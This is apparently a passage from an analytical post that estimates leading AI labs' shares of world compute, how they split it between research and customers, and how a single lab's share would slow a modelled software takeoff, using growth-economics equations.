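OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its power capacity grew only 9.5-fold, so better chips account for much of the gain.

If the world's stock of AI compute tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. OpenAI's 386,000 H100e was then 5.8% of all AI compute sold, and its share rose to 8.7% over the next year. Compute sold is a more consistent basis for comparing years than compute installed, because the installation lag may have changed. Assuming the average growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world total was about 2 million H100e at the end of 2023, and OpenAI's share was around 5%. The 2023 figures are much rougher, partly because OpenAI's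 0.2 GW is rounded and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

The size of the rise depends heavily on which estimate for 2024 is right. By the spending method, OpenAI had 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 7.6% of the compute sold by then, and its share was 8.2% a year later, so its compute grew only slightly faster than the rest of the world's in 2025. Epoch AI has good reasons to prefer the power method, but two estimates a year apart are weak evidence of a trend.

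OpenAI may not have been the leader throughout. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2024 is 420,000 H100e (interval 214,000 to 775,000), slightly above its median for OpenAI. The DeepMind estimate relies on an assumption about how Google divided its compute internally that year, which Epoch AI calls "a fairly unprincipled guess", so the ranking is even less certain for 2024 than for 2025.

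### The five labs together

The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million operating if installation lags by one quarter. With a two-quarter lag, only 12 million would be operating, and the estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta would also be lower. The five labs' total would then be about 5.3 million H100e, or 45%. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

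It gives no full breakdown of the rest. Smaller developers of language models use some of it, as do companies that run "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Some is used for generating images and video, for work on biology or robotics, and for choosing what people see on social media. But the five labs' share grew from about 22% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2024 to 31% a year later.

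### Has the leader changed in 2026?

No published estimate settles how much of the world's AI compute the largest lab uses. Epoch AI's figures for the five labs, first released in September 2026, stop at December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Secured capacity includes data centers that don't exist yet, so it can't be compared with the 1.9 GW operating in 2025. In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) listed ten outside partners and described OpenAI's first chip of its own, but gave no new total.

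Spending suggests that Anthropic has narrowed the gap with OpenAI. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, as Cape Fear Advisors reported from the prospectus. That was nearly 80% of OpenAI's average rate, up from 42% in 2025. Anthropic probably has less compute than this spending suggests, because it rents so much at short notice and at high prices. OpenAI was probably still ahead in late 2026.

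SpaceXAI is unlikely to have taken the lead. SpaceX's two Colossus sites grew to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but Anthropic rented part of that, leaving only about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab. About 280,000 more was due to go to Google from October.

Google is the company most likely to have overtaken OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. Some of those TPUs go to Anthropic and other outside customers, and the newest were probably not yet installed. But if DeepMind got even a third of them, it would gain about 670,000 H100e.

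### What peak arithmetic leaves out

A share measured in H100e is a share of peak 8-bit arithmetic, and chips with the same peak can do different amounts of work. When a language model writes a reply, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory for each token, and they often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. For example, Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100e, even though the H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory.

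Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for memory and for communication between chips, but Epoch has not published the labs' shares on this basis. The advantage of newer chips in running AI agents may favor OpenAI, which added about 78% of its H100e during 2025, whereas about 67% of the compute sold worldwide was less than a year old.

Epoch AI's count also includes idle chips, and Friar acknowledges that OpenAI's capacity sometimes exceeds its usage. Idle chips would reduce the work a lab does today, but in a takeoff they would be the easiest to give to automated researchers, so it makes sense to include them here.

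A lab's total also includes chips that aren't connected by a fast network. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single data center had 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and even by December the Rainier campus held only about 40% of Anthropic's compute. OpenAI's chips are spread across many sites and several suppliers. With 1 million H100e, a lab could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, but it might not be able to use all those chips together to train one much larger model. Automated researchers are easier to spread across sites, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and many experiments fit inside one building.

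## How a lab divides its compute

OpenAI spent about half of its compute on research in 2025 and half on serving customers. Since it had about 11% of the world's operating AI compute, its research compute was between 5% and 6% of the world total. Anthropic had less compute overall but used a larger share of it for research. These splits come mostly from financial figures, because no lab publishes a full account of how it uses its chips.

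### What each use contributes

A final training run turns a lab's latest improvements in algorithms and data into the model it releases, which may then do the next round of research. Training runs can take three months or more, which Chan and colleagues list among the things that could slow a takeoff. A lab can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained.

Labs run experiments to find ways to improve their models. Before a final training run, a lab tests ideas at several scales and trains models it will never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A lab that stopped experimenting could still train a larger model, but it would soon run out of ways to get a better one from the same chips.

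Labs also use compute to generate training data, such as a model's own successful attempts at problems. This use may grow. Chan and colleagues cite one projection in which the supply of internet data grows too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

Internal AI labor designs experiments and studies their results, and in practice the labor and the experiments overlap. When an AI agent writes and launches a training script, the agent's own tokens count as labor and the training run counts as an experiment.

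Customer inference improves the software only indirectly. It brings in the money for everything else, and customers' complaints and conversations show the lab where its models fail.

### OpenAI's budget in 2024

*Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, by Epoch AI, gives the most detailed breakdown for a leading lab. It starts from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but it was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

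Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A middle value from each range gives a cost of roughly $400 million. All the final runs together came to about $500 million.

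| Use of compute, OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Fraction of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Customer inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and the two-year assumption is a guess. If OpenAI charged the whole research cost to 2024, research and training took 69% of its compute spending instead of 74%. If it spread the cost over three years, they took 77%. The finding that final training runs took only a small part of R&D compute is more robust. Even with every input to the GPT-4.5 cost estimate at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

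The "experiments" row is what remains after subtracting the final runs, so it also includes data generation and any unreleased models.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% if video model training is excluded. These percentages are all shares of spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments involve failed jobs and waiting. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently, OpenAI's 10% of R&D compute spending would have paid for about 18% of the arithmetic.

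### Research and customers since 2024

OpenAI's spending on inference has since grown much faster than its spending on research. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending. Epoch AI also reported an earlier projection of about $9 billion, which would make the share 55%. It used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Tom's Hardware used newer figures from the prospectus to calculate the minimum that Anthropic spent on training, research and its own use of Claude.

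| Lab and period | Research and training | Customer inference | Research fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
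| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's research compute still grew quickly. If the 2024 split applied to its chips at the end of that year, OpenAI had about 280,000 H100e for research, and a year later it had nearly 900,000. The world's stock of AI compute also tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's research compute stayed between 4% and 5% of all AI compute sold. Nearly all the rise in its overall share went to customers.

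Anthropic was giving two-thirds of its compute to research even though it told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, but the cost of serving paying customers only a little more than doubled. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic claims it needs to keep up with its rivals.

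The lab with the most compute may therefore not have the most research compute. Two-thirds of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $6.5 billion, and half of OpenAI's planned quarterly average would be about $6.3 billion. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI hasn't published its split for 2026 and Anthropic pays high prices for short-term capacity. DeepMind could also have been ahead of both at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's rough guess that DeepMind had a million H100e for research is right.

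### Research compute as a share of the world's

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the calculation is short:

**11% of world compute × 50% for research = about 5.5% of world compute**

That is about 870,000 H100e out of 16 million worldwide. A takeoff model that treated all the world's AI compute as one lab's research compute would start with about 18 times as much as the lab actually uses for research.

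If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, as in 2024, the remaining 780,000 H100e were a little under 5% of the world total. Experiments used at most that much, because the remainder also covered data generation and internal AI labor, but OpenAI has not published the split. The AI 2027 scenario's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will later give 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to synthetic data and 5% to 10% to running AI researchers. If OpenAI had given 35% of its compute to experiments, they would have used just under 4% of the world's compute.

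Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Without those figures, economists can't properly estimate the returns to research effort.

### What labs spend on their own agents

Internal AI labor was probably a minor item in the 2024 and 2025 budgets. OpenAI reports that until August 2025, its average worker used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, the company's coding agent.

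OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a year later, by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI measured running time. A person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

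If the top tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 of inference a day and the next 40% used at least $600, the average across all researchers was at least $940. It would be about $3,800 if usage follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its research organization, but if it has 2,000 people, they would have used between $2 million and $8 million of inference a day. OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 averages $137 million a day, so the agents would have taken roughly 1% to 6% of it. The cost to OpenAI was probably lower, because these prices include a profit.

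The experiments that agents launch are in addition to this. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more compute by then.

### How many AI researchers one lab could run

With 2,000 human researchers, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per person would amount to only about 6,000 agents each working an eight-hour day, and its chips could run far more. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run 20 million AI researchers at 500,000 tokens each per day, though they say this figure could be ten times too high or too low. They base their claim that one developer could field the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers" on the low end, 2 million.

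The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100e for inference. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting on memory, Epoch AI estimated that this fleet could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the fleet could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Estimated usage was within this range, at around 20 trillion tokens a day. That figure assumes 4,000 tokens for each of ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages, plus an allowance for outside developers.

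The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, OpenAI could run about 80 million AI workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that took a person one hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

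If an expert-level system needed 100 times as much compute as today's models, the estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000. A top researcher's day also includes judgment that the benchmark used to estimate the 500,000 tokens may not test. Today's models can't do the whole job, however many tokens they use.

OpenAI's usage suggests a smaller workforce. Its researchers averaged at least $940 of usage and 3.1 agent-workdays each, so an agent-workday cost at least $300 at the prices outside customers pay. At that price, OpenAI's entire compute budget of $137 million a day would buy at most about 450,000 agent-workdays. If serving the models took only 15 cents of each dollar customers paid, as in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, the budget would buy about 3 million. That is near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range, and it would leave no compute for experiments.

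If OpenAI kept its customers and put a tenth of its research compute into internal AI labor, Chan and colleagues' method would give about 2 million AI researchers instead of 20 million. Either workforce would have little compute for experiments. Twenty million researchers sharing 780,000 H100e would each get one H100 for less than an hour a day.

Even 200,000 would be many times the human research staff of any lab. Chan and colleagues estimate that efficiency improvements at the current pace would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold over months or years.

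### Taking compute from customers

A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customer inference can at most double its research compute by moving all its inference compute to research. In general, a lab can multiply its research compute by at most one divided by the fraction it already uses for research. Anthropic uses at least 66% of its compute for research, so its limit is about 1.5 times. The machines that its cloud partners use to serve Claude took up to about 13% of its compute in early 2026. If Anthropic can't redirect them, the limit is closer to 1.3 times.

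A doubling equals about six months of ordinary growth at OpenAI, whose compute has been roughly quadrupling each year. The lab can make this gain only once, and after that it needs more chips or better software to go any faster.

The gain in a single use of compute could be much larger. Suppose a lab spends half its compute on research and half on customer inference, and only a twentieth of its research compute goes to internal AI labor. If it gave all its customer inference to AI researchers, it would have 21 times as many of them without changing its experiments. It could also get ten times as many by putting half of its research compute into AI labor, which would mean cutting experiments or training but taking nothing from customers. The size of the AI workforce early in a takeoff may therefore depend as much on how a lab divides its research compute as on how much compute it takes from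 customers.

OpenAI has shown that a lab can shift research compute between models within a week. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training and experiments it analyzed, and increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. Moving chips away from customers should also be technically easy, since those chips already run models, but it would cost much more.

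Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Moving each dollar of that compute to research would have cost it almost seven dollars in revenue. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

It could probably afford that loss for a while. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for compute at its third-quarter rate for more than three years. But its largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, and at that rate the money would last about 15 months. Investors might lend more to a company that could convince them it was in the middle of a takeoff.

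Lost customers would be harder to replace. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and many would move to a competitor within days if Claude stopped working. Their payments would help the competitor buy compute. Anthropic would also stop learning from how those customers use its models, including about failures that its own tests miss.

A lab is more likely to cut part of its service. The obvious first cut is service to free users, but Anthropic spent at most 7% of its compute on them in the first half of 2026, so dropping them all would have increased its research compute by no more than 11%. OpenAI may have more to gain, because it serves around a billion people, most of whom probably pay nothing. Either company could also raise prices. When customers want more compute than a lab can supply, a higher price could free some chips for research with little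 or no loss of revenue.

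## How takeoff speed changes with one firm's share

A lab that doubled its research compute by turning customers away probably wouldn't double the pace of its research, because the extra researchers would repeat some of each other's work. A standard equation from growth economics that accounts for this duplication, applied to a single developer, suggests that a takeoff on 11% of the world's AI compute would run about three times slower than one on all of it. The true factor could be as low as two or as high as nine, mostly because nobody knows how well AI research can proceed in parallel.

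### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Researchers have since applied it to software, including Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. The version here splits research into experiments and labor, as Davidson and Houlden of Forethought do:

**dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · R^λ**

**R = E^α · L^(1−α)**

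| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software level |
| dA/dt | How much A rises per unit of time |
| R | Research input, which combines experiments and labor |
| E | Experiment compute |
| L | Research labor, human or AI |
| α | Weight of experiment compute in R, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | Parallelization exponent |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises |
| δ | A constant that converts research input into a pace of progress |

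Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, **g = δ · A^(−β) · R^λ**. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better improves half as fast for the same research input. If α is 0.5, doubling experiment compute alone raises R by only 41%, and so does doubling labor alone. (Davidson and Houlden use α for the weight on labor, so their formulas look reversed.)

After full automation, chips supply the research labor, L. If K is the compute that runs AI researchers and A is the level of software, then **L = A · K**, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that this is exact only if every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run models. If the improvements make models more capable instead, the equation requires the "potentially questionable" assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to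 A.

None of these papers puts one firm's share into the equation, so the results for s that follow are an original derivation. Let W be the world's AI compute and s the developer's share of it. Suppose the developer spends a fraction x of its compute on experiments and a fraction y on AI researchers, whatever its size. Then E = x·s·W and K = y·s·W, and substituting them gives

**g = δ · (x^α · y^(1−α) · W)^λ · s^λ · A^(λ(1−α)−β)**

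The share appears once, as s^λ, and it multiplies everything else.

### Whether progress accelerates

Progress speeds up if the growth rate rises as software improves, which requires a positive exponent on A:

**λ(1−α) > β**

This condition doesn't depend on s, so if a developer with all of the world's compute could have a self-sustaining takeoff, a developer with 1% of it could too, though its takeoff would be much slower. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the condition's two sides, λ(1−α)/β, so they don't depend on s either.

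*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. The paper adds up the elasticities for every route by which better software affects further improvement, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. The equation above has two routes. Better software makes further ideas harder to find, which gives an elasticity of 1−β, and it supplies more AI labor, which adds λ(1−α). The sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ(1−α) exceeds β.

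Elasticities can change during a takeoff. AI labor may become a poor substitute for scarce experiments, which would make acceleration harder to sustain. But the condition for acceleration would still not depend on s as long as doubling both inputs doubled R, because a smaller share reduces experiments and labor in the same proportion. A more serious exception is a lab too small to run an essential experiment at all.

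AI does not yet speed up research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration without humans and growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that gain has been rising.

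### How long each stage takes

A firm's share of world compute, s, multiplies its software growth rate by s^λ at every software level. Its software therefore passes through the same levels as it would with pooled compute, but each stage takes s^(−λ) times as long.

| λ | s = 11% | s = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 times as long | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.0 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.6 | 3.8 times | 5.7 times |
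| 1 | 9.1 times | 18 times |

The 11% column applies when a model pools the world's compute but divides it between research and customers in the same proportions as OpenAI's own compute at the end of 2025. If the model treats all the world's compute as research compute, the 5.5% column applies instead.

Suppose a pooled model predicts that software will improve a thousandfold in four months. A developer with 11% of the compute would take a year to make the same improvement if λ is 0.5, and three years if λ is 1. Developers can add a lot of compute in a year, and OpenAI's recently quadrupled in that time. If the developer's compute also quadrupled during the takeoff, then with λ at 0.5 the pace at the end would be twice what the fixed-compute calculation gives. Correcting for one firm's share therefore overstates the delay if the developer's compute grows.

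Davidson and Houlden found the same pattern when they varied the starting speed in their simulations. Doubling it made the whole takeoff, including its peak, twice as fast. The doubling did not change how far software could improve, because they set that limit separately. A smaller share would likewise lower the peak pace without lowering the final software level, provided the takeoff had time to finish.

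Their formula for the growth rate could mislead readers about the effect of compute, because it shows experiment compute explicitly but the compute that runs AI researchers is included only in a constant. They use 0.6 for λ and weight labor and experiments equally, so cutting experiment compute to 11% slows progress by a factor of 1.9. Cutting both kinds of compute to 11% slows it by a factor of 3.8.

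With λ at 0.5, a share of 8% makes each stage 3.5 times as long as with pooled compute, and a share of 18% makes it 2.4 times as long. Changing λ from 0.3 to 1 affects the length of a stage far more than varying OpenAI's share across its whole plausible range, so an exact estimate of the share isn't very important here.

### The speed-up over the lab's earlier pace

Forecasts often describe a takeoff by how much faster research becomes once AI systems replace the human researchers. The share affects this speed-up less than it affects the pace itself. If a lab employs H human researchers before automation, and its experiment compute stays the same, then

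**pace after ÷ pace before = (A·K ÷ H)^(λ(1−α))**

Experiment compute cancels out, because it already limited the lab's progress before automation. Only K still depends on the share, so the speed-up is proportional to **s^(λ(1−α))**. (Here A is in units that make A·K the number of human researchers the AI systems could replace.)

For example, suppose a lab has 2,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 2 million AI researchers of equal ability. Its research labor rises a thousandfold. With λ and α both at 0.5, research becomes 5.6 times faster. A modeller who counted the AI researchers that all the world's chips could run would get about 18 million researchers and a 9.8-fold speed-up. That speed-up is too high by a factor of 1.7, even though the count includes 16 million AI researchers that the lab doesn't have the chips to run.

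The same formula shows how much a lab gains by reallocating compute. If the lab stopped serving customers and used the freed compute to run 21 times as many AI researchers, as in the earlier example, it would progress about 2.1 times as fast. Doubling both its experiments and its AI researchers would make it 1.4 times as fast. With α at 0.5, a fixed research budget is best split evenly between experiments and AI labor. A lab that had been giving AI labor only a tenth would progress about 29% faster after switching to an even split.

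Making researchers think faster speeds up progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. Davidson and Houlden consider replacing each human with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They apply λ only to the number of systems, since a researcher who thinks faster doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The larger number speeds up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, for a combined speedup of about 15-fold. A developer with fewer chips would presumably run fewer copies at much the same speed. If it had to run them more slowly instead, it would lose more from having a small share.

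### Counting the share twice, or not at all

To forecast with the equation, a modeller must choose δ, usually by finding the value that makes a measure of research input consistent with the recent pace of software progress. The right way to treat s depends on whose research input the modeller used.

Suppose one lab supplies 11% of the world's research input and automation raises research input tenfold. With λ at 0.5, the equation can give three different forecasts, depending on which inputs go into each step.

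| Research input used to fit δ | Research input during the takeoff | Pace compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| One lab's | The same lab's | 3.2 times |
| One lab's | The same lab's, multiplied by s again | 1.05 times |
| One lab's | The world's | 9.5 times |
| The world's | The world's | 3.2 times |
| The world's | One lab's | 1.05 times |

A value of δ fitted to one lab's inputs already reflects how few chips that lab had. Multiplying the inputs by the lab's share of world compute, s, therefore counts the share twice, which makes a threefold acceleration almost disappear. Putting the world's chips into the same model has the opposite effect and overstates the acceleration.

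A δ fitted to the world's inputs is lower than one fitted to a single firm's, because the fit attributes the same progress to about nine times as much research. The modeller then needs to include s if the takeoff happens inside one lab. Leaving s out gives 3.2 times today's pace, which would be right only if every lab automated its research at once and shared the results.

The first and last rows of the table are each internally consistent, but they differ threefold because they make different assumptions about where past progress came from. Fitting δ to one lab counts what it learned from outsiders as its own progress, so the forecast assumes that outside research will keep pace with the lab's. The last row uses a δ fitted to the whole world, which credits everyone's research, but then assumes that the lab gets nothing new from outside. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, and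 algebra alone can't determine where.

A modeller can rely much less on the lab's share of world compute by starting from an observed pace of progress and estimating only how automation would change it. But the share still matters for estimating how many AI researchers the lab could run.

### Evidence on the returns to research effort

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the best-known estimates of r for AI. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

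These figures are for λ/β, without the factor (1−α). They apply if research input as a whole grows with software. In a software-only takeoff, only the labor input grows, so the figures are too high unless experiment compute doesn't matter.

The estimates also measure the research of whole fields. Ho and Whitfill used publication records from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to approximate the number of researchers. The counts leave out work from neighboring fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Counting every vision paper would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language models.

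Ho and Whitfill made another estimate using a single lab's inputs. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the software efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. (These are continuous rates, so 1.1 means roughly a threefold improvement each year.) They put the weight on compute at about 0.67, its approximate share of research spending. Dividing the growth of software by the weighted growth of the inputs gives

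**1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

This is lower than any of the estimates from publications, probably in part because a leading lab grows faster than its field. The size of a lab's share has no effect on r, but a rising share affects the measurement. In 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, while the world's tripled. If compute were the only input, dividing the same software progress by OpenAI's growth instead of the world's would make the estimate of r about 27% lower. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true returns are higher than the lab-based figure because OpenAI also draws on academic research, which grows more slowly.

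| Source and subject | Whose research input | λ/β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Authors in the field | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Authors in the field | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish chess engine | One project's tests | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 0.39 (standard error 0.08) |
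| Ho and Whitfill, three AI subfields | Publications in each field | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.4 on average |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | OpenAI's compute and staff | about 0.96 | not estimated |

None of these sources measured the world's AI compute, so none of them justifies putting the world's chips into a takeoff model.

If experiment compute stays fixed and has a weight (α) of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill have to divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. Even with α at 0.5, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.6 to 0.95, and progress fades after the initial jump.

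Davidson and Houlden nevertheless reach a median r of 1.2. They double the 1.4 for computer vision because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. They add 45% for improvements made after the main training run, which brings r to about 4. Then they reduce it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy improvements that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

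They reduce their estimate by only a quarter to account for experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill reduce theirs by two-thirds. They argue that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that labs haven't been able to run more experiments of that size over time anyway. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and together they affect the estimate more than the original data does. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both a takeoff and progress that fades out.

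### How fast the acceleration would be

Chan and colleagues use the publication-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and ignore limits on compute and data. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

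One firm's share has no direct effect on this timetable, because the first doubling comes from observed progress. The calculation also leaves out any jump on the day AI replaces the human researchers. Including one would expose a problem with the exponents, because with λ at 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast overnight.

The result depends heavily on λ even if r stays the same. With λ at 0.5 and β reduced in proportion, each doubling takes about 91% as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration takes around three and a half years instead of a year and a half. The result also depends on ignoring experiments. Keeping Chan and colleagues' λ and β but setting α to 0.5 makes each doubling take 24% longer than the last, so there is no acceleration.

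Chan and colleagues give reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture, help much more at large scale. Some of the gains attributed to research may therefore have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly omit improvements made after the main training run, so the true returns could be higher.

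### Evidence on parallel research

How much a small share slows a takeoff depends on λ alone, the parameter economists know least about. When research input and software both grow at constant rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4 fits exactly as well as λ = 1 with β = 0.8. Both pairs give the same prediction about whether a takeoff accelerates, but at an 11% share the takeoff is three times slower if λ = 0.5 and nine times slower if λ = 1.

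To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need periods when inputs rose or fell but software did not change with them, and such periods are rare. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, research input and productivity rose so closely together that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, 67 annual observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would.

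For computer vision and reinforcement learning they had even less data, only a single average growth rate for each field. They combined it with a prior, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data, with a median λ of 1. The resulting estimates of 1.4 and 1.5 mostly reflect that assumption. If they were correct, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say there is too little data to estimate the exponents separately.

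Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, offers better evidence. Its developers frequently publish measurements of its playing strength and the number of tests they complete each day. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains in strength into gains in software efficiency, giving 255 usable observations between 2013 and 2024. Because the two series didn't always move together, they could estimate λ separately, at 0.39. With an 11% share, that would make each stage of a takeoff about 2.4 times as long as with pooled compute. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 1.7 to 3.4.

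Stockfish also resembles one firm's research more closely than a count of everyone who publishes in a field does, because the input is a single project's own testing. But a chess engine is much simpler than a frontier AI model, and tests are only part of the research that improves it. The developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could make tests look more or less productive than they are. The shortcut behind the OpenAI estimate of r may also be unreliable. It divides output growth by input growth, which gives 2.4 for Stockfish, while the full model gives 0.83.

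Data from the leading labs would be more convincing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assembles data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but it examines how well labor can replace compute, not how much more progress comes from increasing both. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 for λ and say they know of no good evidence about it.

A value around 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable for now, which makes a takeoff on 11% of the world's compute between 2.4 and 3.8 times slower than one on all of it. The slowdown could be smaller with a very large AI workforce. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress. In practice, some experiments must wait for the results of others, so beyond some point extra researchers would add almost nothing. A lab with millions of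 AI researchers might already be near that point, in which case nine times as many would hardly help.

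## When experiment compute is the bottleneck

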